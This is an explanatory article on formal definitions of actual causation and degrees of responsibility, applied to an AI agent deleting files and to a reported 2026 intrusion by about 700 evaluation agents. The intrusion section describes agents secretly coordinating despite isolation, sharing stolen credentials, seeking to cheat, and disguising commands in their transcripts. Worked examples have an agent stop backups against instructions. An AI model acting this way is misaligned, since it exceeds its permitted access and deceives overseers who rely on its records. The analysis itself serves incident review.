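Setting O to 0 also sets A to 0, and the file survives, so the owner's mark is a cause by itself under the modified definition. The agent's mark is not part of a cause, because the file is still deleted if A is set to 0 while O is 1, and the pair of marks isn't minimal. An agent that follows the rule "do not be a cause, or part of a cause, of a deletion" could therefore mark any file that someone else had already marked, as long as it did so only because of that earlier mark.

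Rosenberg and Glymour raised this objection in 2018 with the example of a gang whose members all shoot a victim on their leader's order. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, a result they consider morally intolerable. Under Beckers's definition, each member is a cause because each shot is sufficient by itself. The objection doesn't depend on a moral judgment about the gang. Whether an actor decided independently or followed someone else seems relevant to blame, but it is odd for that to determine whether the actor's mark contributed to removing the file.

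The modified definition can also change its verdict when nothing that happened has changed. Take the earlier night when the owner deleted a marked file by hand while the job was off:

G = (A ∧ J) ∨ O

In that case, the owner would have deleted the file anyway, and the agent's mark was not a cause. If the owner instead deletes files by hand only when the job is off, so that O = 1 − J, then setting A to 0 and J to 1 saves the file, because the owner does nothing and the job finds no mark. Neither change alone saves the file, so the mark is part of a cause, although nothing ever acted on it. Beckers's definition is simpler to apply in every version of this case he considers, because it counts the mark as a cause if and only if the job ran.

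### Rerouting a file sync

A harder case for these definitions is an action that changes how an outcome comes about without affecting whether it does. Suppose a nightly sync delivers the file to another office. It normally uses server 1, and the agent switches it to server 2. Both servers work, and the file arrives. Let S = 1 if the agent makes the switch, V₁ = 1 if the file goes through server 1, V₂ = 1 if it goes through server 2, and D = 1 if it arrives:

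V₁ = 1 − S

V₂ = S

D = V₁ ∨ V₂

| | S | V₁ | V₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S set to 0, V₁ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is not a but-for cause of delivery. But V₁ was actually 0, so the modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows an investigator to hold it at 0. If S is then set to 0, the file goes through neither server and doesn't arrive. The definition therefore counts the switch as a cause of delivery, and the witness consists of V₁, its value 0 and the alternative S = 0. Most people would say that the agent caused the file to arrive through server 2, not that it caused the file to arrive.

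The sufficiency-based definitions don't avoid this. Beckers proves that any single event that is a cause under the modified definition is also a cause under the one he recommends. Under Counterfactual NESS, the switch is again a cause, because switching leads to the delivery through V₂, while not switching would have led to it through V₁. Only the earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens excludes the switch, because not switching would also have NESS-caused the delivery.

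The switch is hard to exclude because its equations are the same as those for early preemption without the marker that connects the agent's command to the job. The switch corresponds to the delete command, server 2 to the command's removal of the file, and server 1 to the job. A definition that uses only the equations and the context therefore can't count the delete command as a cause of the file's absence while denying that the switch is a cause of delivery. Beckers and Vennekens's definition is consistent here only because it denies that either one is a cause.

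The verdict changes if a single variable represents the route. Let T be the server the file goes through, with T = 0 if it goes through neither. Then T = 2 if S = 1, T = 1 if S = 0, and D = 1 if T is not 0. Changing S from 1 to 0 doesn't prevent delivery, because the file still arrives if T is held at 2 and goes through server 1 if T is allowed to change. Beckers analyses the railway switch in this form, and under his recommended definition flipping the switch isn't a cause of the train's arrival.

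However, the result under Beckers's own definition can change when a third server is added. Suppose that without the switch, a load balancer would have chosen between server 1 and server 3 depending on traffic. Switching is still sufficient by itself to fix T, but not switching no longer is. By the reasoning of an abstract example in his paper, the switch then becomes a cause of delivery, even though the third working server did not make delivery depend any more on the agent. Beckers finds both answers plausible in that example, but the comparison with the two-server model makes it hard to defend calling the switch a cause.

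| Model | But-for | Beckers and Vennekens | Counterfactual NESS | Beckers's recommended definition | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per server | No | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| One variable for the route | No | No | No | No | No |
| One variable for the route, with load balancer | No | No | No | Cause | No |

An investigator can avoid most of the trouble by including the route in the description of the outcome. Whether the message is "delivered through server 2" depends on the switch in all three models, but whether it is "delivered" does not depend on the switch in any of them.

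### The action that made the outcome true

The second family uses the situation calculus, a logic of actions. Batusov and Soutchanski proposed the family's basic definition in 2018. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, Khan and Soutchanski reach an equivalent definition by requiring that a cause contribute to the outcome, that no other action preempted it, and that its effect last to the end of the log.

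An investigator needs the state at the start, a complete list of actions in order, and rules for each action that specify when it is possible and what it changes. The outcome must be false at the start and true at the end. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, give the condition for the primary cause. An action a, performed in state s_a, is the primary cause of outcome φ in the log s if:

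¬φ[s_a] ∧ ∀s′ (do(a, s_a) ≤ s′ ≤ s → φ[s′])

φ was false just before the primary cause and true in every state from then on. Earlier actions can be indirect causes. To find them, we take as a new outcome whatever had to be true for the primary cause to be possible and to have its effect, and search the log before the primary cause for the action that made it true. We repeat this for each action we find, until no logged action made the condition true.

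In an example log, the file is present at the start and has no hold. A delete command is possible unless there is a hold, and it leaves the file absent. The owner can restore the file only if it is absent, and restoring it places a hold. A hold can be lifted only if there is one. The job can always run, and it deletes the file if there is no hold.

| Line | Time | Action | State afterwards | Role in the absence at 09:00 |
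|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:00 | Agent deletes the file | Absent, no hold | Indirect cause |
| 2 | 01:15 | Owner restores the file | There, hold | Indirect cause |
| 3 | 01:30 | Agent lifts the hold | There, no hold | Indirect cause |
| 4 | 02:00 | Job runs and deletes the file | Absent, no hold | Primary cause |
| 5 | 02:10 | Agent runs the delete command | Absent, no hold | None |

The file became absent in line 1, but the owner restored it in line 2. It became absent for good in line 4, so the job's run in that line is the primary cause. The run could leave the file absent only if the file was already absent or had no hold. That condition was false after line 2, and line 3 made it true by lifting the hold. The hold could be lifted only because line 2 had placed it, and the file could be restored only because line 1 had made it absent. Line 1 required that there be no hold, which was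 true from the start, so the chain ends there.

Line 3 is the most useful part of the result because it identifies the agent's lifting of the hold as a cause of the deletion, even though the job deleted the file. It is also the only line that passes the but-for test. If the agent had not lifted the hold, the hold would have stopped both the job and the agent's last command at 02:10. If the job had not run, that command would have deleted the file ten minutes later.

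It is harder to accept that the owner's restoration of the file in line 2 counts as a cause of its absence. The owner was trying to save the file, which would otherwise have been absent since 01:00. Khan and colleagues get the same result for a power plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired, and fails again. The repair is a cause of the final failure because a system that has already failed can't fail again. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, lines 3 and 4 are causes and lines 1 and 2 are not.

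The length of the chain can depend on trivial details of the commands. If lifting a hold that doesn't exist did nothing instead of producing an error, line 3 would have no precondition, and lines 1 and 2 would drop out of the chain. The full chain is best understood as an account of how each step made the next one possible, and a reviewer who wants to assign fault would have to shorten it.

### What happens when the main cause is removed

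Khan and Soutchanski object that the Halpern–Pearl practice of holding variables fixed can contradict the model's equations. Their definition avoids this because it uses only states that the environment passed through during the logged actions.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless offer a counterfactual check on the primary cause. The check replaces the primary cause with an action that has no effect, then does the same to any action that becomes the primary cause in its place, until there is none left. In the folder, replacing the job's run makes the agent's command at 02:10 the primary cause, and replacing that too leaves the file in place. Khan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when this process ends, either the outcome no longer occurs or the remaining log is no longer possible.

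They also warn against reading too much into the proof. The outcome would also disappear under this procedure if the cause were defined as the last action in the log that has any effect. The check therefore shows that the definition has a reasonable property, but it doesn't show that the definition picks the right action.

The search takes less computation than under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, because an investigator goes back through the log once for each link in the chain and doesn't have to test combinations of variables. Khan and Soutchanski's preliminary program took under 0.02 seconds on their examples, including one with about 20 blocks to move. These examples are small, so the program may not be as fast on a busy file server.

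### Overdetermination and the order of marks

The two families of definitions differ most clearly on overdetermination. Suppose the agent marks the file at 01:50, the job marks it at 02:00, and the sweep removes it at 03:00. The sweep is the primary cause. It required at least one mark, a condition that held from 01:50 onward, so the agent's mark is an indirect cause and the job's mark is not a cause. If the job had marked the file first, its mark would be the indirect cause and the agent's would not be a cause.

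| What happened | Candidate | Counterfactual NESS and Beckers's recommended definition | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the file, job arrives later | Agent's deletion | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Agent deletes the file, job arrives later | Job's run | No | No | No |
| Both mark the file, agent first | Agent's mark | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
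| Both mark the file, agent first | Job's mark | Cause | Part of a cause | No |
| Owner marks the file, agent copies the mark | Agent's mark | Cause | No | No |
| Agent places no hold although asked to, job deletes the file | Agent's omission | Cause | Cause | No |

Treating the first sufficient mark as the only cause is reasonable if the second actor changed nothing, as when the job finds a mark and skips the file. It is less reasonable if each actor has its own mark and the sweep reads both. The second mark is then excluded only because it came ten minutes later, although the sweep would have removed the file in the same way with either mark alone.

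The definition also requires an order of actions, which the records may not contain. If the agent marks a copy on the owner's laptop and the job marks the copy on the server before the two copies sync, neither event happened before the other in Lamport's sense. Any log that lists one first orders them arbitrarily, and the verdict depends on that order. Khan and Soutchanski leave partially ordered logs to future work.

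*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (Karimian, 2025) covers actors that move at the same moment. Earlier situation-calculus definitions assume one action at a time. In Karimian's framework, every agent moves at each step, and the combined moves determine how the state changes. The chain of causes can then contain several independent sets of moves, each sufficient for the outcome, and the thesis gives a way to separate them. This brings the approach closer to NESS, since two simultaneous marks no longer need an arbitrary order.

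### Gradual and uncertain effects

Many outcomes in a shared environment occur some time after the action that led to them. For example, a disk that fills gradually may become full long after the action responsible. Khan and colleagues extend the definition to such "hybrid" domains, in which actions start and stop processes that change quantities over time.

In their example, a reactor core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, the cooling system fails at 15, someone measures the radiation at 20, and someone fixes the pipe at 26. The temperature rises by 35 degrees per second with only the rupture and by 100 with both faults. It reaches 300 at 15 seconds, 800 at 20 and 1,000 at 22. The last action before the core reached 1,000 degrees was the radiation measurement, which had no effect on the temperature. Under the definition, the cause is instead the action that started the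 process running when the temperature crossed that threshold, which here is the failure of the cooling system.

By the same rule, if a disk fills up while the agent's export and the nightly backup are both writing to it, the primary cause is whichever started second, even if the other wrote most of the data. Khan and colleagues cover only primary causes in this setting, so their definition does not count the process that started first as a cause. If one process filled the disk alone and was already running when the log begins, there is no primary cause.

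In a hybrid domain, gradual effects also allow a preempted action to come before the action that preempted it, whereas in an ordinary log it comes after. For example, if nobody had fixed the pipe, the rupture alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds, so an investigator who removes the cooling failure must also consider the rupture.

Khan and colleagues use deterministic rules in their hybrid examples and cite separate work from 2025 that extends the approach to nondeterministic domains. Chance matters less in this approach than in the Halpern–Pearl framework when the question is only which action made the outcome true, because the log records which of the possible results occurred. It still matters when the question is what would have happened if an action had been different.

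### What an investigator has to supply

The sufficiency-based definitions need the same causal model as the Halpern–Pearl definitions, with equations even for the owner's reactions. The benefit is that the model can include omissions. If the owner asks the agent to place a hold and the agent doesn't, the missing hold is an ordinary value of a variable.

The sequence-based definitions don't need equations for why each actor acted. The log lists what the agent, the owner and the job did, and the rules cover only how those actions affect the folder. This suits agents whose decisions nobody can predict and software whose commands have well-documented effects. But only actions can be causes, so the chain contains only the job's run and not the agent's failure to place the hold.

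The log must also be complete. If the job's run is missing from the five lines above, the log implies that the file still exists after line 3, and the agent's command at 02:10 would be identified as the primary cause. The remaining four lines would not look wrong, because they are consistent with the file's absence at 09:00.

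## Contributory causes and degrees of responsibility

The definitions described so far sort events into causes and non-causes but don't measure how much each event contributed, which matters when several actors' actions combine. A contributory cause is one of several events that either produce the outcome only together or each add to it.

### Joint necessity and removed safeguards

Suppose the file has a hold and the cleanup job is off. The owner lifts the hold at 23:00, and the agent deletes the file at 01:00. In this section, let L = 1 if the owner lifts the hold and A = 1 if the agent issues the delete command:

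G = L ∧ A

Setting either L or A to 0 gives G = 0, so both events are but-for causes, and therefore causes under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Neither action would have done harm by itself, but if that ruled them out as causes, the file's absence would have no cause.

An agent that removes a safeguard is in the same position. Suppose a backup job copies the folder at 23:30 every night. Someone creates a file in the afternoon, so that night's backup would be its first copy. At 23:00 the agent stops the backup job to speed up its own work, and at 08:00 a colleague deletes the file. Let B = 1 if the agent stops the backup, C = 1 if the colleague deletes the file and N = 1 if nobody can recover the file at 09:00:

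N = B ∧ C

The agent stopped the backups and the colleague deleted the file, so both are but-for causes of the permanent loss. Only the colleague caused the deletion, so an investigator who asks who deleted the file won't identify the agent. The file's provenance won't identify the agent either, because the agent never touched the file. The equation would be the same if the agent had stopped the backups in March and the colleague had deleted a file in June, although anyone could have restarted the backup job in between.

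### Counting the changes needed

Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a measure that he and the computer scientist Hana Chockler proposed in 2004. An event that isn't a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is:

1/(k + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the cause. Holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change. A but-for cause needs no changes, so its degree is 1. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1.

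| What happened | Agent | Other actor |
|---|---|---|
| Owner lifts the hold, agent deletes the file | 1 | Owner: 1 |
| Agent and job both mark the file, one mark is enough | 1/2 | Job: 1/2 |
| Agent and job both mark the file, the sweep needs both marks | 1 | Job: 1 |
| Agent deletes the file, job arrives later | 1 | Job: 0 |

In the two rows about marks, each mark is a cause under the updated definition, which Halpern uses here, whether the sweep needs one mark or two. Only the degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases.

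The degree of 1 in the last row assumes that the job runs, finds an unprotected file and leaves it alone, which looked odd earlier. An investigator who rejects that as too abnormal can suppose instead that the job didn't run. This counts as one change, so the agent's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. Halpern reports the same two possible values for Suzy's throw.

### Adding up to a threshold

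Suppose an empty disk holds 100 GB. In one night the agent writes 60 GB, a person writes 50 GB and a job writes 50 GB. Let A, P and J be 1 if the agent, the person and the job write their data, and let D = 1 if the data don't fit:

D = 1 if 60A + 50P + 50J > 100; otherwise D = 0

| Who writes | Total | Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, person and job | 160 GB | Yes |
| Agent and person | 110 GB | Yes |
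| Agent and job | 110 GB | Yes |
| Person and job | 100 GB | No |
| Any one of them | 60 GB at most | No |

Without the agent's write, the other two fit exactly, so the agent's write is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. Without the person's write, the total is 110 GB, which still overflows. Once the job's write is removed, the total is 110 GB with the person's write and 60 GB without it, so the overflow depends on the person's write. This takes one other change, so the person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the job 1/2.

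These degrees add up to 2, and those of the six winning votes in a 6–5 election add up to 6. They need not add up to 1, because each degree measures, for one actor, how far the actual night was from one on which the outcome depended on that actor.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a total among the participants. To calculate it, we add the actors one at a time, in every possible order, and note whose write produces the overflow.

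| Order | Running total (GB) | Overflow comes with |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, person, job | 60, 110, 160 | Person |
| Agent, job, person | 60, 110, 160 | Job |
| Person, agent, job | 50, 110, 160 | Agent |
| Job, agent, person | 50, 110, 160 | Agent |
| Person, job, agent | 50, 100, 160 | Agent |
| Job, person, agent | 50, 100, 160 | Agent |

The agent's value is 4/6, or 2/3, and the person and the job have 1/6 each. For larger groups there is a formula. With n actors, and v(S) = 1 if the actors in group S would produce the outcome by themselves, actor i's value is:

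Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over all groups S that don't contain i. For the person, the only nonzero term comes from the group containing just the agent, and it equals 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6.

The values add up to 1 because each order contains exactly one write that takes the total over the limit. The disk starts without an overflow, overflows by the time everyone has written, and adding a writer never reverses an overflow.

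Neither the degree of responsibility nor the Shapley value measures how much data an actor wrote. The agent wrote 37.5% of the data but has a Shapley value of 67%. If the disk held 99 GB, any two of the writes would overflow it, so all three degrees would be 1/2 and all three Shapley values 1/3, even though the size of each write was unchanged. Gigabytes written are the better basis for sharing a storage bill. The degree is suited to judging whether one actor could have prevented the overflow, and the Shapley value to dividing a fixed cost of the overflow.

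The orders in the Shapley calculation are also hypothetical. If the agent actually wrote first and the person second, the disk overflowed during the person's write. By the order-based definitions, the person's write is the primary cause, the agent's write is an indirect cause, and the job's write is not a cause. Averaging over orders seems fair if the timing was an accident of scheduling, but less fair if the person could see that the disk was nearly full.

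The degree of responsibility can also depend on which amounts an actor could have written. Suppose the agent writes 110 GB and the job writes 3 GB. If the agent could only write all 110 GB or nothing, the job isn't a cause. But if the agent could have written any whole number of gigabytes, the job has a degree of 1/2, because the overflow would have depended on the job if the agent had written 98 GB. Halpern gives the example of two voters who control 8 and 3 votes. If the larger voter can split its votes, the smaller one has a degree of 1/2, and it would still have that degree if it had one vote and the larger voter had a thousand.

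Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and suggests some variants. One gives weights to the variables, and another counts how many of the possible changes make the event decisive. Under the second variant, only three of the agent's 110 smaller amounts in the disk example (98, 99 and 100 GB) would make the job decisive, so the job's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 3/110, or about 3%. He cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggesting that people use something like the original measure, and later work arguing that they also consider how many ways there are to make an event decisive.

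### Omissions

Depending on the baseline, an agent that could have placed a hold but did nothing while the job deleted the file can count as a but-for cause of the file's absence. So can everyone else who had permission to place one. If twelve agents and three people have that permission, there are fifteen such omissions, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. A colleague on holiday gets the same degree as the agent whose task was to protect the folder. The Shapley value doesn't distinguish between them either, since it assigns each a fifteenth of the outcome when the job's run is taken as given.

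Halpern discusses the same problem in a hospital with 100 doctors, where the one assigned to a patient forgets to give the treatment. One solution is to leave the other 99 out of the model, so that their inaction becomes part of the context. This works, but it means the modeler decides who can be a cause before the analysis begins.

His other solution keeps all the doctors in the model and ranks possible situations by how normal they are. Doctors typically treat only the patients assigned to them. Treatment by the assigned doctor would have been more normal than what happened, which was that nobody treated the patient, but treatment by an unassigned doctor would have been less normal. If only situations at least as normal as the actual one count, only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause.

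The same approach suits an agent that skips a required check. Suppose the owner's instructions require the agent to check at 01:30 whether another copy of the file exists, and to place a hold if there is none. The agent skips the check, and the job deletes the file. Let Q = 1 if the agent checks and S = 1 if this is the only copy:

G = 1 − (Q ∧ S)

If S = 1, the skipped check is a cause, because the file survives when Q is set to 1. If S = 0, the agent would have found another copy if it had checked and would have placed no hold, so the job would have deleted the file anyway. The agent then broke its instructions but did not cause the deletion. The equation also assumes that the agent would have placed the hold if it had found that the file was the only copy. An investigator needs evidence for that from the agent's behaviour on other nights.

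Philosophers disagree about omissions in general. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, set out four positions, using the example of a neighbour who doesn't water a holidaymaker's flowers in hot weather. Applied to the folder, they give:

| Position on omissions | Agent that skipped a required check | Agents that merely had permission |
|---|---|---|
| They are never causes | No | No |
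| They are always causes if the outcome depended on them | Cause | Cause |
| They have a secondary causal status | Secondary | Secondary |
| It depends on whether someone ought to have acted | Cause | No |

The view that omissions are never causes needs a clear line between doing and not doing. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether holding one's breath is an action or the absence of breathing. The line is no clearer for software. If a program asks the agent whether to extend a hold and the agent answers "no", the agent has acted, but the result is the same as if it had ignored the question.

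The last position fits incident reviews best, since an agent usually has written instructions. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised a difficulty with it. If everybody knows that the neighbour is unreliable, it is unclear whether watering the flowers was the normal thing to expect, and a reputation for negligence might become a defence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing such a neighbour. Similarly, if an agent skips its check on most nights, many people would hold whoever kept deploying it partly responsible.

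### What the actor knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for the actor's uncertainty. It is the actor's average degree of responsibility across the situations the actor considered possible, weighted by how probable the actor thought each one was.

Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. After they all shoot, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

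In the disk example, the agent's degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs the investigator uses. Suppose that, before writing its 60 GB, the agent thought the person and the job each had a 10% chance of writing that night, independently of each other. The chance that neither would write was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and in that case the disk would not overflow. In every other case, the overflow depends on the agent's write, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Its degree of blame is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the agent had read the job's schedule, which lists a 50 GB write every night, it would have known that its write would overflow the disk, and its degree of blame would be 1.

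The definition of degree of blame doesn't specify which beliefs to use. Halpern notes that legal theories have considered what someone actually believed, what they should have believed and what they believed afterwards. A doctor who didn't know about a drug's side effects has a degree of blame of 0 by the first standard, but a high one by the second if the side effects were well documented and a blood-pressure test would have revealed the danger. An agent's transcript can show whether it opened the schedule, but it usually won't contain the probabilities needed for the calculation, so a reviewer has to supply them.

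Everyday judgments also draw on more than causation and knowledge. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, use five factors from psychology: whether someone acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. They gave 32 language models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The models only partly agreed with human annotators, and larger models agreed more. A reviewer who asks a language model to apportion blame shouldn't assume that people would apportion it the same way.

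### Why people name one cause

When the owner lifts the hold and the agent deletes the file, both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but most people would name only one of them as the cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example. Someone who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00 arrives at 6:10 because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have prevented the delay, but people name the traffic as the cause because it was unusual.

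Halpern and Hitchcock rank causes by how normal their witnesses are. They call an assignment of values to all the variables a world, and they write s ⪰ s′ if world s is at least as normal as world s′. Normality can be based on statistical frequency, morality, law, an organisation's policies or the way a machine is supposed to work. The witness for a cause is the world that shows that the outcome depends on it. The more normal the witness, the more readily people should name that cause.

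| World | L | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for the agent's deletion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Witness for the owner's lifting of the hold | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the owner was free to lift holds and the agent had orders not to delete anything, the agent's witness is the more normal one, and people will name the agent as the cause. If company policy required the hold to stay and the agent was doing routine tidying, people will name the owner, even though the equation is still G = L ∧ A.

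Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and others support this. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist then has none left to write down an important message. Participants' agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and they tended to disagree that the assistant did.

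Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7. The professor was rated 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When they changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done the same thing. People's rating of one contributor therefore depends partly on what the others were entitled to do.

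The ranking also explains why people treat some necessary conditions as background. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people name the match as the cause because oxygen is almost always present. Similarly, in Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times, the tool's deletion stands out as the cause if developer tools normally have broad access, while the misconfiguration stands out if their access is normally tight.

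Whether people call the removal of a safeguard the cause depends largely on the intent of the person who acts later. In a legal example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Their ranking favours Anne's negligence as the cause if Bob was merely careless, and Bob's malice if he acted maliciously. By the same reasoning, people would tend to name the agent that stopped the backups against instructions as the cause if the colleague deleted the file by mistake, and the colleague if the deletion was sabotage.

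Halpern and Hitchcock's rule goes further than ranking causes. It excludes contingencies that are less normal than the actual events, so it can remove a but-for cause from the list. Suppose the owner routinely lifts the hold every Friday. Leaving it in place would be less normal than lifting it, so under this rule the lifting isn't a cause, even though the file would have survived without it.

John Stuart Mill and Lewis both criticized this kind of selection. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and Lewis called the selection "invidious". Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are the objective part, and that judgments of actual causation serve to find suitable targets for correction. That is a good reason to rank causes but a weak reason to omit any. For example, a reviewer who omits the owner's Friday routine misses the easiest way to prevent another deletion.

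Halpern also warns that someone who can choose the ordering freely can rule out any cause they like. A review panel can guard against this by taking its norms from documents written before the incident, such as the agent's instructions. The norms must also be specific. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule like "don't cause problems" can't help identify causes, because nobody can tell whether someone broke it until they know who caused the problem. The rule "do not cause a deletion" has the same defect.

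### How people judge a person and an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Fifty people took part in the first, and Carro and Lagnado recruited about 160 for each of the others. Each participant read one version of the hacking story described earlier and rated each contributor's causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome from 0 to 100. Participants also judged how likely the hacking would have been without each contributor.

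| Story | Causality: person | Causality: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, person carries it out | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

When one side gave the order and the other carried it out, participants rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, whichever role the person had. When one side chose the hacking on its own, participants gave that side the higher rating, but a person who did so scored 93 and an AI scored 80.

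Counterfactual dependence doesn't explain these ratings. In the first story, participants thought the hacking was about equally unlikely without the person (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), yet they rated the person 20 points higher as a cause. Norms alone don't explain the gap either, because both took part in the same crime. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse. This explanation fits the results, though the experiments didn't measure perceived freedom directly.

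The ratings also shifted when the story had more contributors. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored safety test results or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal and the human user as less causal than before, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. In the version where the person only asked for money, the person's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, while the language model was rated 69 and the tool 78.

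Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, counting the AI as several contributors doesn't change anyone's degree of responsibility, since every necessary contributor keeps a degree of 1. With Shapley values, a person and an AI who are both necessary each have 1/2, but the person's share falls to 1/3 if the AI counts as two necessary parts. An incident report that lists the model, the tools and the software separately may therefore lead readers to assign less responsibility to the person, without adding any facts about what the person did. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because different groups of participants read the two versions. All five experiments also used variations on one fictional crime, and the stories specified exactly who did what, which the records of a real incident often don't.

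### About 700 agents and one intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face had far more contributors. OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks, and the agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with one another. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

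METR and OpenAI traced some actions to individual agents. METR identified the agent that started the main message board and another that coordinated many of the others. It estimates that, while active, this coordinator sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its technical report also describes one agent that found user credentials exposed online and posted them for the others to use.

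These findings establish who did what, but not whether the intrusion depended on any one agent. Another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and agents had built a similar channel in May, so the others might have found a way to communicate without the main board's founder. The coordinator's 10% measures its activity during those periods, and an agent that received an assignment might have done the same work anyway. The sample was also only 30, so the true share of agents that received assignments could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. OpenAI also reports that two agents independently gained the same access on the same day, and that agents in separate evaluations repeated a step that one had already taken.

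METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. This is good evidence that no single agent was sufficient, but not that any single agent was necessary. With so many agents doing similar work, most of them probably weren't necessary.

Each agent's responsibility would be hard to quantify. Calculating an agent's degree of responsibility requires knowing how many other agents would have to be removed before the outcome depended on that agent, and neither report estimates this. Calculating an exact Shapley value requires knowing which groups of agents would have succeeded, and 700 agents can form more than 10²¹⁰ groups. Giving each agent 1/700 of the responsibility would avoid these calculations, but the coordinator would get the same share as an agent that joined on the last day.

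Some contributing causes weren't agents. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for its products, and says those safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the absence of those safeguards resembles the stopped backup job. But this is the company's assessment of its own product, and detecting an attack stops it only if a person or an automatic control acts on the warning.

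OpenAI may also have contributed by not stopping an earlier run. On June 27, after an alert, its responders linked unusual network activity to an evaluation in which agents were using an earlier message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is less clear whether the July intrusion depended on that advice, because OpenAI took the compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents found a new way to communicate the next day. Stopping the June run might have changed little unless it had also led OpenAI to postpone the July tests or isolate the agents better.

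The evidence about individual agents has weaknesses too. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, although it describes such agents as often unreliable. Its data also lacked a small fraction of the communication. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions so that the record showed a different command from the one they ran. All the cases of disguise METR saw were small in scale, but the transcript alone can't establish what the agent did in those steps.

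## Effects that pass through other actors' decisions

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the coordinating agent exerted much of its influence through other agents that took its assignments. An agent in the shared folder can likewise bring about a deletion without deleting anything itself. Suppose the cleanup job is off and there is no hold. At 17:00 the agent reports to the owner that the file is obsolete, and at 17:20 the owner deletes it. The owner is the author of the deletion, but whether the agent's report was a cause of the file's absence at 09:00 the next morning depends on how one models the owner's decision.

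### The owner's decision as a response or as a background fact

Let M = 1 if the agent sends the report and D = 1 if the owner deletes the file, so that G = D. In one model, the owner decides in response to the report, so D = M. In another, the owner had already decided to clear out the folder that afternoon, so D = V, where V is a background variable with the value 1.

| Model | Intervention | D | G |
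|---|---|---|---|
| D = M | None | 1 | 1 |
| D = M | M ← 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D = V | None | 1 | 1 |
| D = V | M ← 0 | 1 | 1 |

The report is a but-for cause in the first model. In the second, nothing connects M to G, so the report isn't a cause under any version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

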